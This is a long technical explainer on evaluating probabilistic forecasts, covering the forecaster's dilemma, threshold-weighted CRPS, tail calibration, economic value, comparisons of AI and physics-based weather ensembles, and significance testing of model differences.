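The alarmist gets a perfect score because the evaluator scores only the flood days, which leaves out all 961 false alarms. A forecaster who expects this kind of evaluation has to choose between stating her real beliefs and scoring well, a problem named in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015).

A short calculation shows what the restricted score rewards. Let g be the true density, and multiply a proper score S by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome. The expected score is

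∫ w(y) g(y) S(F, y) dy.

When outcomes have density g and a proper score S(F, y) is multiplied by a weight w(y), the expected weighted score of F equals, apart from a constant factor, its expected score under S if outcomes had a density proportional to w(y)g(y). Since S is proper, the best forecast is that density instead of g. Scoring only outcomes above a threshold r means setting w to 1 above r and 0 below it, so forecasters get the best expected score by treating an extreme as certain.

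Lerch and colleagues showed the effect with 10,000 simulated cases. The outcomes had variance 1, of which one third was predictable. A perfect forecaster knew the predictable part, an unconditional forecaster always issued the standard normal distribution, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to the perfect forecast. The last column of the table uses a score explained below.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, outcomes above 1.64 only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
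|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast is centred on 0.67 on average, because most of an outcome that high comes from the unpredictable part. The extremist's forecast is closer, centred on 3.17 on average. If outcomes were much more predictable, the perfect forecaster would score better on extreme cases too, so the dilemma is worst for quantities that are hard to predict, like economic growth and earthquakes.

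Evaluating forecasts only on extreme outcomes can also mislead in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US economic growth and inflation over 106 quarters. For growth in the current quarter, a model with changing coefficients and volatility had a lower (better) CRPS than a simpler one, 0.292 against 0.330. On the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth, the simpler model scored slightly better, 0.654 against 0.659. For inflation, restricting the evaluation to the highest values made all four models seem better at forecasting a year ahead than at forecasting the current quarter.

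### The threshold-weighted CRPS

The *threshold-weighted CRPS* emphasises extremes without discarding any cases. It adds a weight to the threshold form of the CRPS:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

The weight w(z) is never negative. To focus on values above r, an evaluator can set w(z) to 1 for thresholds z ≥ r and 0 for z < r.

The weight now depends on the threshold z, not on the outcome y. Multiplying the Brier score at each threshold by a fixed number doesn't change which forecast is best, so the weighted sum is still proper. The evaluator may use different thresholds for different places and months, but must choose them without looking at the outcomes being scored.

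For an ensemble, the score is the ordinary CRPS computed after raising every member below r to r, and the outcome too if it is below r. This is another case of transforming before scoring.

With a threshold of 35 °C, raising lower values to the threshold turns an ensemble of 31, 34, 36 and 39 °C into 35, 35, 36 and 39 °C. If the temperature reaches 37 °C, the score is 0.94 °C. If it reaches only 30 °C, the outcome becomes 35 °C and the score is 0.44 °C, a penalty for the false alarm. An ensemble with every member below 35 °C would score 2 °C on the hot day and zero on the cool one. The restricted score leaves out the cool day, so it can't penalise false alarms.

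In the simulation, the weighted score ranks the extremist last by a clear margin. For weak economic growth in the current quarter, the more flexible model again scores better, with 0.052 against 0.062. But the weighted score barely separates the perfect forecaster from the unconditional one, and with this choice of weight it is not strictly proper, because it does not depend on how the forecast distributes probability below r.

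The threshold-weighted CRPS can also mislead when the archive contains few extremes. If no outcome exceeds the threshold r, the score in every case is the integral of (1 − F(z))² above r, so the forecaster who gives the least probability to extremes scores best. If an event has a true chance of one in 1,000 each day, about 90% of 100-day archives will not contain it, and in all of those a forecaster who calls it impossible gets a perfect score. The score is still proper, because this forecaster does badly enough in the other 10% to have a worse average score than one who gives the true probability, but an evaluator usually has only one archive.

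Lerch and colleagues ran simulations with 100 cases from a heavy-tailed distribution. One forecast was an equal mixture of the true distribution and a normal distribution, and the other was the normal distribution alone. As the weighted score's threshold rose, significant results in favour of the mixture, which was the better forecast, disappeared, while those in favour of the normal distribution became more common. Lerch and colleagues concluded that weighted scores generally offer little advantage over unweighted ones for detecting which forecast is better.

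### Why scores can't separate tails reliably

A larger archive solves the problem at any fixed threshold, but proper scores have a more basic limit. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that a forecast with a completely wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible. Taillardat and colleagues had already shown this for the weighted CRPS, and Brehmer and Strokorb extended it to every proper score with finite expected values.

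The proof mixes a little of a heavy-tailed distribution H into the true distribution G. Let M = λH + (1 − λ)G, where λ is small, and write S(F, G) for the expected score of F when outcomes follow G. If outcomes followed M, forecasting M would be at least as good as forecasting G:

(1 − λ)S(M, G) + λS(M, H) ≤ (1 − λ)S(G, G) + λS(G, H).

Propriety also means that S(M, H) is at least S(H, H). Putting this in and rearranging gives

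S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ [λ/(1 − λ)] × [S(G, H) − S(H, H)].

The right-hand side shrinks to zero with λ. But however small λ is, H eventually dominates the tail of M.

For example, let the true distribution G be standard normal, and let H be a distribution in which the probability of exceeding z is 1/z³ for any z above 1. With λ = 0.001, the mixture's expected CRPS is about one part in a million worse than G's, and its expected log score is at most 0.001 worse. Yet the mixture's probability of a value above 6 is about one in 216,000, while the true probability is about one in a billion.

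How much this matters depends on what the forecast is for. The theorem concerns properties of the far tail, such as the largest possible value or the rate at which probabilities eventually fall. Brehmer and Strokorb note that users seldom need these for their own sake. An insurer is more likely to need a high quantile or the average loss beyond it, and suitable scores exist for both.

Sample size is often the tighter constraint, as *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also notes. If one forecast gives an event its correct probability of one in 10,000 and another gives it one in 20,000, an evaluator using the Brier score needs about a million independent cases to have an 80% chance of telling them apart, with a 5% false alarm rate. The event would happen in about 100 of those cases.

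### Calibration in the tail

Forecasters can also check calibration in the tail directly. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) introduces a general definition of calibration for extremes and shows that ordinary calibration does not always imply it. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) describes two conditions for tail calibration, one for how often extremes occur and one for how severe they are.

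To check occurrence, an evaluator divides the number of times the outcome exceeded a threshold by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it. This *occurrence ratio* should be 1, and a higher value means the forecasts predicted too few extremes. To check severity, the evaluator finds the position of each outcome above the threshold within the part of the forecast distribution that is also above the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 35 °C and a forecast gave a 4% chance of exceeding it and a 1% chance of exceeding 37 °C, an outcome of 37 °C has a position of 0.75. These positions should be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

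Selecting cases by outcome doesn't bias the severity check because the evaluator truncates the forecast at the same threshold. But a climatological forecast can pass both checks, so they can't replace a score.

### Relative economic value

A score averages over many possible uses of a forecast. *Relative economic value* instead measures how much money the forecast saves one kind of user. The user can pay C to prepare for an event, or do nothing and lose L if it happens. If the chance of the event is p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so preparing is worthwhile when p exceeds C/L.

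Let s be the share of days with the event. Suppose that, following the forecast, the user prepares on a share a of days, and the event catches her unprepared on a share m. Her average daily expense is

E(forecast) = aC + mL.

Without a forecast, she would do best either to prepare every day or never to prepare, so E(climate) is the smaller of C and sL. With perfect foresight, she would prepare only when necessary, so E(perfect) = sC. The relative economic value is

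[E(climate) − E(forecast)] / [E(climate) − E(perfect)].

It is 1 for perfect foresight and 0 for a forecast that saves nothing.

In the flood example, suppose an unprepared shop suffers €20,000 of damage in a flood and sandbags cost €1,000 a day. C/L is 0.05, so the owner puts out sandbags on the 100 risky days but not on the other 900, when nine floods occur. Her average daily expense is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.009 × 20,000 = €280. Never preparing would cost €780 a day and perfect foresight €39, so the value is 500/741, or 0.67. The table shows the value for other costs.

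| Cost of preparing | C/L | Daily expense without forecast | Daily expense with forecast | Relative economic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.005 | €100 | €100 | 0 |
| €1,000 | 0.05 | €780 | €280 | 0.67 |
| €4,000 | 0.2 | €780 | €580 | 0.32 |
| €10,000 | 0.5 | €780 | €780 | 0 |

The forecast has no value for someone who would prepare every day anyway, or who would act only if the chance were above 50%. The alarmist's forecast has a value of −0.30 for the shop owner with €1,000 sandbags, because following it means paying for them every day.

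Price and colleagues argue that the Brier score gives too much weight to probability thresholds that hardly matter for severe weather, where the ratio of the cost of protection to the loss it would prevent (C/L) is typically around 0.01 to 0.2. Small ensembles estimate probabilities at the low end of this range poorly. For example, an event with a 1% chance appears in no member of a 50-member ensemble about 60% of the time.

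They report the value at whichever probability threshold works best on the test data, not at C/L. The resulting value estimates what users could gain after recalibrating the forecast and can't be negative, but it hides miscalibration. A forecaster who said 3% on the risky days and 0.1% on the others would get the same 0.67, although a shop owner who took those probabilities at face value would never put out sandbags.

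### Economic value of GenCast and FGN

Price and colleagues compared GenCast with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2019, using 50 members from each. They defined extreme heat as a temperature above the 99.99th percentile for that location, which occurs about once in seven years. One day ahead, GenCast's forecasts of extreme heat had 1.9 times the economic value of ECMWF's for a user with a cost/loss ratio of 0.05. GenCast also had higher value at five and seven days, and for strong winds. For tropical cyclones and a cost/loss ratio of 0.01, its value was 11% higher than ECMWF's at one day and 106% higher at five days.

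The percentiles come from 2016 to 2022, which includes the test year, so the thresholds depend partly on the outcomes being scored. Each model was also scored against a different analysis as the truth.

Alet and colleagues then compared FGN with a version of GenCast adapted for operational use, using the same analysis for both. For the 99.99th percentile in 2023, FGN matched GenCast on temperature and beat it on wind speed 10 m above the ground. The percentile means something different here because they calculated it separately for each month and time of day, so an unusually warm January night can count as extreme heat. Each group has only about 700 values from 24 years of data, so the percentile is close to the highest of them.

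### AI ensembles and record-breaking heat

Critics have doubted that AI models can forecast events more extreme than any in their training data. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models underestimated record-breaking heat compared with physics-based models, but they mainly tested models that make single forecasts. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison using ensembles and reached the opposite conclusion in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*.

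They argue that the earlier comparison was unfair. A model trained on squared error forecasts something close to the mean, which is rarely extreme, while ECMWF's high-resolution single forecast represents one possible future. For record events, that forecast was above the mean of ECMWF's ensemble more than 80% of the time. Looking only at days when a record fell favours the warmer forecast, as expected from the forecaster's dilemma.

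Wessel and colleagues tested temperature forecasts for all land areas in 2022, from 12 hours to five days ahead. They compared GenCast (56 members), FGN (64) and the ECMWF ensemble (50). They also included a version of the ECMWF ensemble with a statistical correction to its mean and spread, which is closer to what weather services issue. They counted a record whenever the temperature exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and hour. The first two rows below cover forecasts three days ahead, and the last covers all lead times.

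| Measure for record heat | ECMWF | ECMWF, corrected | GenCast | FGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score over ECMWF | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Occurrence ratio | 1.48 | 0.72 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.97 |
| Records above every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

The threshold-weighted CRPS improved similarly. FGN's occurrence ratio is notable because one might expect training on the CRPS to favour forecasts that are too narrow.

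The last row covers only the days with records, so it does not count false alarms. The corrected ensemble looks as good as the AI models in this row because it missed few records, which is partly a result of forecasting too many. It predicted almost 40% more records than occurred, according to its occurrence ratio, and its Brier score was clearly worse than that of either AI model.

Deciding when a record has occurred is a more serious difficulty. The main results use ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth, but the past maximums come from ERA5, which has a coarser grid. A mountain valley that is always warmer in the operational analysis can therefore appear to break records on ordinary days. The operational analysis contained 795,818 record cases and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. Both AI models had trained on the operational analysis, so they could learn such differences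 and get credit for predicting the resulting records.

With ERA5 as the truth, the AI models lost most of their advantage, and the ECMWF ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. By contrast, an older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5 and tested on 2020, clearly beat the ECMWF ensemble against ERA5 but did worst of all the models against the operational analysis.

Measurements from 5,778 weather stations offer a better test, because Wessel and colleagues compared each station with its own past. FGN improved the Brier score for records by 10% at three days ahead and 19% at three and a half days, while GenCast improved it by 7% and 16% at the same lead times. About half of station records still exceeded every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the ECMWF ensemble. The AI models therefore had an advantage for heat in 2022, but it was probably smaller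 than the main results suggest.

One year contains a limited number of heatwaves, and each produces records at thousands of neighbouring grid points, so the evidence is weaker than the number of cases suggests. The results also don't show how far AI models can extrapolate. Wessel and colleagues suggest testing this by retraining the models on data without extreme events.

Forecasts of extreme rain are harder to test because such rain covers smaller areas and varies more from place to place. Rasp and colleagues tested WeatherNext 3's rain forecasts only at thresholds up to 4 mm in six hours, which is moderate rain, because correct forecasts of heavier rain were too rare for a reliable comparison.

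## Comparing two models

Developers usually report a model comparison as a percentage, such as WeatherNext 3's improvement of about 5% in CRPS over its predecessor. How much such a figure means depends on the reference forecast, the number of independent cases, the data used as truth and how the evaluator averages the scores.

### The reference forecast

A model can have high skill against a weak reference and almost none against a strong one. The table uses scores from the electricity-price comparison by Lettner and colleagues. The first reference repeats the price from a week earlier and adds random errors from the training years. The second uses prices at the same hour on the last 28 days. The third is the small quantile model trained only on the German–Luxembourg market.

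| Model | CRPS | Skill against last week's price (30.16) | Skill against 28-day record (19.90) | Skill against quantile model (16.87) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronosX (small), after further training | 13.86 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Moirai (base), without further training | 16.63 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Normalizing flow | 24.23 | 0.20 | −0.22 | −0.44 |

A paper that used only the first reference could present the normalizing flow as a success. All the models' scores are divided by the same number, so the choice of reference doesn't affect their order, but it changes whether they seem worth using. Lettner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test against LEAR and DNN-EPF, two established models in their field that might have been harder to beat than the 28-day record.

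For weather, the usual reference is climatology, and it should depend on the season. Suppose summer days average 16 °C warmer than winter days, and temperatures within each season have a standard deviation of 4 °C. A forecast that reduces the uncertainty to 3 °C has a CRPS of 1.69 °C. A separate climatology for each season scores 2.26 °C, so the forecast's skill is 0.25. A single distribution for both seasons scores 5.13 °C, so using it as the reference raises the forecast's skill to 0.67. Most of that skill comes from knowing the time of year, since the seasonal climatology alone has a skill of 0.56 against the single distribution.

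Pooling different places causes the same problem. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine two islands where the weather is unpredictable, so forecasters can only issue each island's climatology. Suppose temperatures have a mean of +1 on one island and −1 on the other, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. The chance of a temperature above zero is then 84% on the first island, 16% on the second and 50% overall. A constant forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, while the climatological forecasts score 0.13. Their skill relative to the constant forecast is 0.47, even though the forecasters cannot predict the weather on either island. Hamill and Juras recommend using a separate climatology for each place or season, which reduces the skill to zero.

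### Is the difference larger than chance?

An evaluator should compare two models on the same cases, using the difference between their scores in each case. With temperature forecasts, for example, some days are hard for every model, and much of this shared variation cancels in the difference. If each model's CRPS has a standard deviation of 1 °C across days and the two scores have a correlation of 0.95, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.32 °C. Testing the models on separate sets of days would take 20 times as many days per model for the same precision.

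The *Diebold–Mariano test* divides the average difference by its standard error. A result beyond about ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The difficulty is estimating the standard error, because successive differences are often correlated. Schlegel (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules*, gives the squared standard error for n forecasts made h steps ahead as

(1/n) × [γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁)].

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γₖ is the covariance between differences k cases apart. The sum stops at h − 1 because forecasts issued further apart no longer overlap. In practice, the differences can stay correlated for longer, for example when one model is better in a type of weather that lasts for weeks. A common alternative, the Newey–West estimate, includes more covariances but gives less weight to those with larger k. For small samples, Schlegel also describes a correction that shrinks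 the test statistic, by 16% for 60 daily forecasts made ten days ahead.

Suppose model A beats model B by an average of 0.15 °C over 360 daily forecasts. The daily differences in score have a standard deviation of 1 °C, and their correlation is 0.5 between successive days, 0.25 between days two apart, 0.125 between days three apart, and so on. These correlations add up to 1, so the variance of the average is 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 times what it would be if the differences were independent. The 360 forecasts therefore estimate the average difference only as precisely as 120 independent ones would.

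A *block bootstrap* accounts for the dependence without a formula for the standard error. The evaluator cuts the archive into blocks of consecutive cases, draws blocks at random with replacement until the new archive is as long as the original, and recalculates the average difference. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much the average varies by chance. Blocks that are long enough preserve the correlation between neighbouring days. The table shows what each method would typically give in this example.

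| Method | Effective number of cases | Standard error (°C) | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating days as independent | 360 | 0.053 | 2.85 |
| Bootstrap with 3-day blocks | 196 | 0.071 | 2.10 |
| Newey–West with four lags | 162 | 0.079 | 1.91 |
| Bootstrap with 15-day blocks | 132 | 0.087 | 1.72 |
| Full correlation | 120 | 0.091 | 1.64 |

Model A's lead is not significant, but treating the days as independent makes it look highly significant, and even a bootstrap with short blocks makes it look significant. Longer blocks capture more of the correlation between days but leave fewer blocks to resample.

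This matters for the sea-level forecasts of Howard and Barnes, who used three-week blocks for forecasts issued every week. Successive 12-week forecasts share 11 weeks of unpredictable weather, so their errors may stay correlated for much longer than three weeks. They report significant CRPS skill at every lead time, but the evidence at 12 weeks is probably weaker than their intervals suggest.

Neighbouring grid points on a map are also dependent. The simplest solution is to average the score over the map first, so that each date contributes only one difference.

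Small improvements need long tests. According to *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores* (2015), an ECMWF report, a change in five-day forecasts must exceed 1% to be significant with 60 forecasts, while many useful developments improve scores by less than 0.5%. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, detecting a 0.5% change would take about 240 forecasts. WeatherNext 3's six-week test against ECMWF's AI ensemble had only 84 starting times, but its average lead of 10% was far larger. (Separately developed models share fewer errors than two versions of the same model, so they also need a larger lead.)

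A significant Diebold–Mariano result applies to the two trained models, not to the methods behind them. Retraining the same network from a different random start could change its score by more than the difference between the models. Lettner and colleagues used the test to choose input data but not for their main comparisons, and they trained each model only once. To decide which method is better, they would have needed to test several trained copies of each.

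### Many tests at once

AI weather papers often present results as a scorecard, with one coloured cell for each combination of variable, region and lead time. The scorecards by Lang and colleagues cover four statistics, three regions and 15 lead times, so a single variable can fill 180 cells. If two models were equally good, about nine of these cells would show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance. Lang and colleagues also mark differences that reach the 99.7% level, where chance would produce about one false result in every 360 cells.

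The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 180 tests, a cell then needs a difference of about 3.6 standard errors to be significant. This is stricter than necessary on a scorecard because the cells are related, and a model that does well on day five by luck will probably do well on day six too. False positives also tend to appear in patches for this reason, so a solid patch of one colour is weaker evidence than it looks.

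A resampling test can allow for these links. For each block of dates, the evaluator randomly keeps all the score differences or reverses all their signs, as if the two models had been swapped. The evaluator then records the largest standardised difference on the scorecard and repeats the process many times. A cell in the original scorecard counts as significant only if its standardised difference exceeds 95% of these maximums.

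### Testing while the results come in

The usual tests assume that the evaluator fixes the number of cases in advance. In practice, evaluators can be tempted to stop once a new model is ahead, or to continue for another month if it is not quite ahead. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated such decisions and found that common tests with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% could have an actual rate of up to 15%.

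They propose *e-values* instead. An e-value is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. It can be understood as the payout from a €1 bet against that hypothesis. For a yes-or-no event, let p be the established forecast and q the new one. The hypothesis is that p is at least as good, and the e-value is

1 + λ[S(p, y) − S(q, y)]/D,

where D is how much worse q scores than p if the outcome goes against q, and λ is the share of the money at stake.

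Suppose p is 30%, q is 50%, λ is 0.5 and S is the Brier score. If it stays dry, q scores 0.16 worse and the bet pays €0.50. If it rains, q scores 0.24 better and the bet pays €1.75. The average payout exceeds €1 only if the true chance of rain is above 40%, which is exactly when q has the better expected Brier score.

For forecasts one step ahead, the evaluator multiplies the daily e-values and may stop at any time, rejecting the hypothesis if the product reaches 20, the same threshold as in the running calibration test by Allen and colleagues. This test has lower power than one of fixed length, so it usually takes longer to detect a real difference. The hypothesis is that p is at least as good as q every day, so rejecting it shows only that q is better in some situations.

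*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) tests the average difference instead, using confidence intervals that stay valid no matter how often the evaluator updates them. One application compares FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with Las Vegas betting odds over 25,165 baseball games. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends sequential testing to several models at once and applies it to forecasts of Covid-19 deaths and wind gusts.

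### Which data count as the truth

For low-level wind and temperature, the coarse version of AIFS-CRPS scored better when verified against ECMWF's analysis, while the finer version scored better when verified against weather balloon measurements. Both comparisons used the same forecasts, so differences in how the two versions were trained can't explain why the ranking changed.

One likely reason is that Lang and colleagues compared forecasts with the analysis on a common 1.5° grid, which limited how much fine detail could improve the scores. A weather balloon measures conditions at a particular place, where that detail matters more. Balloon launches are also concentrated over land, while the analysis covers the whole globe.

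A model trained on an analysis also learns the analysis's errors, which gave the AI models an advantage in the comparison of record heat. If an analysis is always 1 °C too warm in one valley and forecasts are scored against it, a model trained on it will show no bias there, while a model that forecasts the valley correctly will appear 1 °C too cold.

WeatherNext 3 provides a direct test because it makes two rainfall forecasts. One comes from training on IMERG, a NASA satellite product, and the other from training on PARDIG, an estimate that Google derived from radar in space. Rasp and colleagues found that the IMERG forecast had lower errors when scored against IMERG, but the PARDIG forecast was better when scored against ground-based radar in the United States.

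The measured improvement also depends on which observations are treated as the truth. At short lead times, the PARDIG forecast reduced the CRPS compared with earlier models by up to 60% against IMERG, up to 30% against ground radar and up to 10% against rain gauges. The gauge comparison used daily totals instead of six-hour ones, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the IMERG figure alone would lead a reader to expect a much larger improvement than was measured at rain gauges.

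Scoring each model against its own analysis avoids favouring either one, but the two models are then scored against different outcomes. In the six-week test, Rasp and colleagues scored WeatherNext 3 and AIFS-CRPS against two versions of the same ECMWF data, converted to the comparison grid in different ways. They report that even this difference meaningfully affected the scores. Independent measurements that neither model was trained on are the safest choice when enough are available.

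### How observation error changes the ranking

Measurement errors generally favour wider forecasts, as *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) explains. The measured value varies more around the forecast than the true value does, so the best forecast of the measurement is wider than the best forecast of the truth.

Suppose the true temperature has a standard deviation of 1 °C around the forecast mean, and the thermometer's error also has a standard deviation of 1 °C. The table compares a correct forecast with one that is 50% too wide.

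| Outcome used for scoring | CRPS, correct forecast | CRPS, forecast 50% too wide |
|---|---|---|
| True temperature | 0.564 | 0.592 |
| Measured temperature | 0.818 | 0.799 |
| Measured temperature, with similar errors added to the members | 0.798 | 0.811 |

With measurement error, the wrong forecast ranks first, and more data would only make the evaluator more confident in that ranking. Adding random errors of the right size to the ensemble members restores the correct order. But the gap between the forecasts' scores is less than half what it was when they were scored against the true temperature, so it takes more cases to detect. The scores also remain higher than they would be without measurement error, so an evaluator can't compare the score of a model tested against accurate instruments with that of a model tested against poor ones.

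This effect may have contributed to the reversal for AIFS-CRPS. The finer version had more spread than the coarse one for most variables, and that extra spread would worsen its score less when the truth contained measurement errors.

An analysis can also have the opposite effect and favour narrow forecasts. Where observations are scarce, it stays close to a short-range forecast from a physical model. If the model under evaluation makes errors similar to the physical model's, the analysis will be closer to the evaluated model's forecasts than the real weather is. If the analysis lies 30% of the way from the true value to the forecast mean, the measured errors are 30% smaller than the real ones, and the spread with the best expected score is 0.7 times the correct spread.

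### Averaging over different quantities

*Recurrent Barycenter Encoder* (2026) notes that changing all prices from euros to cents multiplies every CRPS by 100 but leaves the ratio between two models' scores the same. However, if an evaluator averages the scores for temperature and pressure without weights, switching from pascals to hectopascals could change which model has the better average score.

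Large values can dominate even when the units are the same. Suppose two models forecast weekly infections in a large country and a small one.

| Forecast | CRPS, large country | CRPS, small country | Total CRPS | Average skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 120 | 5 | 125 | 0 |
| Model A | 90 | 4 | 94 | 0.23 |
| Model B | 100 | 2 | 102 | 0.38 |

Model A has the better total because it does better in the large country, but model B has the better average skill because it does much better in the small one. *Forking-Sequences* (2025) divides the total by the sum of the absolute outcomes for its time-series forecasts. Doing that here would still put model A first, because it divides both totals by the same number. The total suits someone buying vaccines for both countries from one budget, and the average skill is more suitable when each country should count equally.

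Taking logarithms before scoring also reduces the influence of large values. *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (2023) computed the CRPS this way to limit the effect of the extreme forecasts that models often make while an epidemic grows exponentially. Forecasting twice the actual number of cases is then penalized as much as forecasting half, whereas on the original scale it is penalized twice as much.

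The ranking can therefore reverse. Suppose next week's case count has a median of 1,000, and its logarithm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. Two forecasts have the right spread on the logarithmic scale, but each has the wrong median.

| Forecast median | CRPS of cases | CRPS of the logarithm of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 448 | 0.54 |
| 1,800 | 565 | 0.45 |

The low forecast is better on the original scale because it misses by fewer cases. The high forecast is better on the logarithmic scale because 1,800 is too high by a factor of 1.8, while 500 is too low by a factor of 2. Both versions of the score are proper, and the correct forecast would beat both forecasts on either scale. A hospital that needs to know how many beds to prepare should use the original scale. The logarithmic scale is better for judging whether a model gets the growth rate right.

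The log score avoids this problem because a smooth, reversible transformation changes every forecaster's score by the same amount. Du illustrates the contrast with the CRPS using two forecasts. On the original scale, their CRPS ranking reverses at an outcome of 11.5. When the quantity is cubed, the ranking reverses at 1,700, which corresponds to about 11.9 on the original scale. The two scales therefore give opposite rankings for any outcome between 11.5 and 11.9.

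Electricity prices are sometimes zero or negative, so an evaluator can't simply take their logarithm. To make price spikes count for less, the evaluator can use a transformation that also accepts zero and negative values, such as the inverse hyperbolic sine. It is nearly linear close to zero and behaves like a logarithm for large values. Where it starts to bend depends on the units, so the evaluator should fix the scale before seeing the scores.
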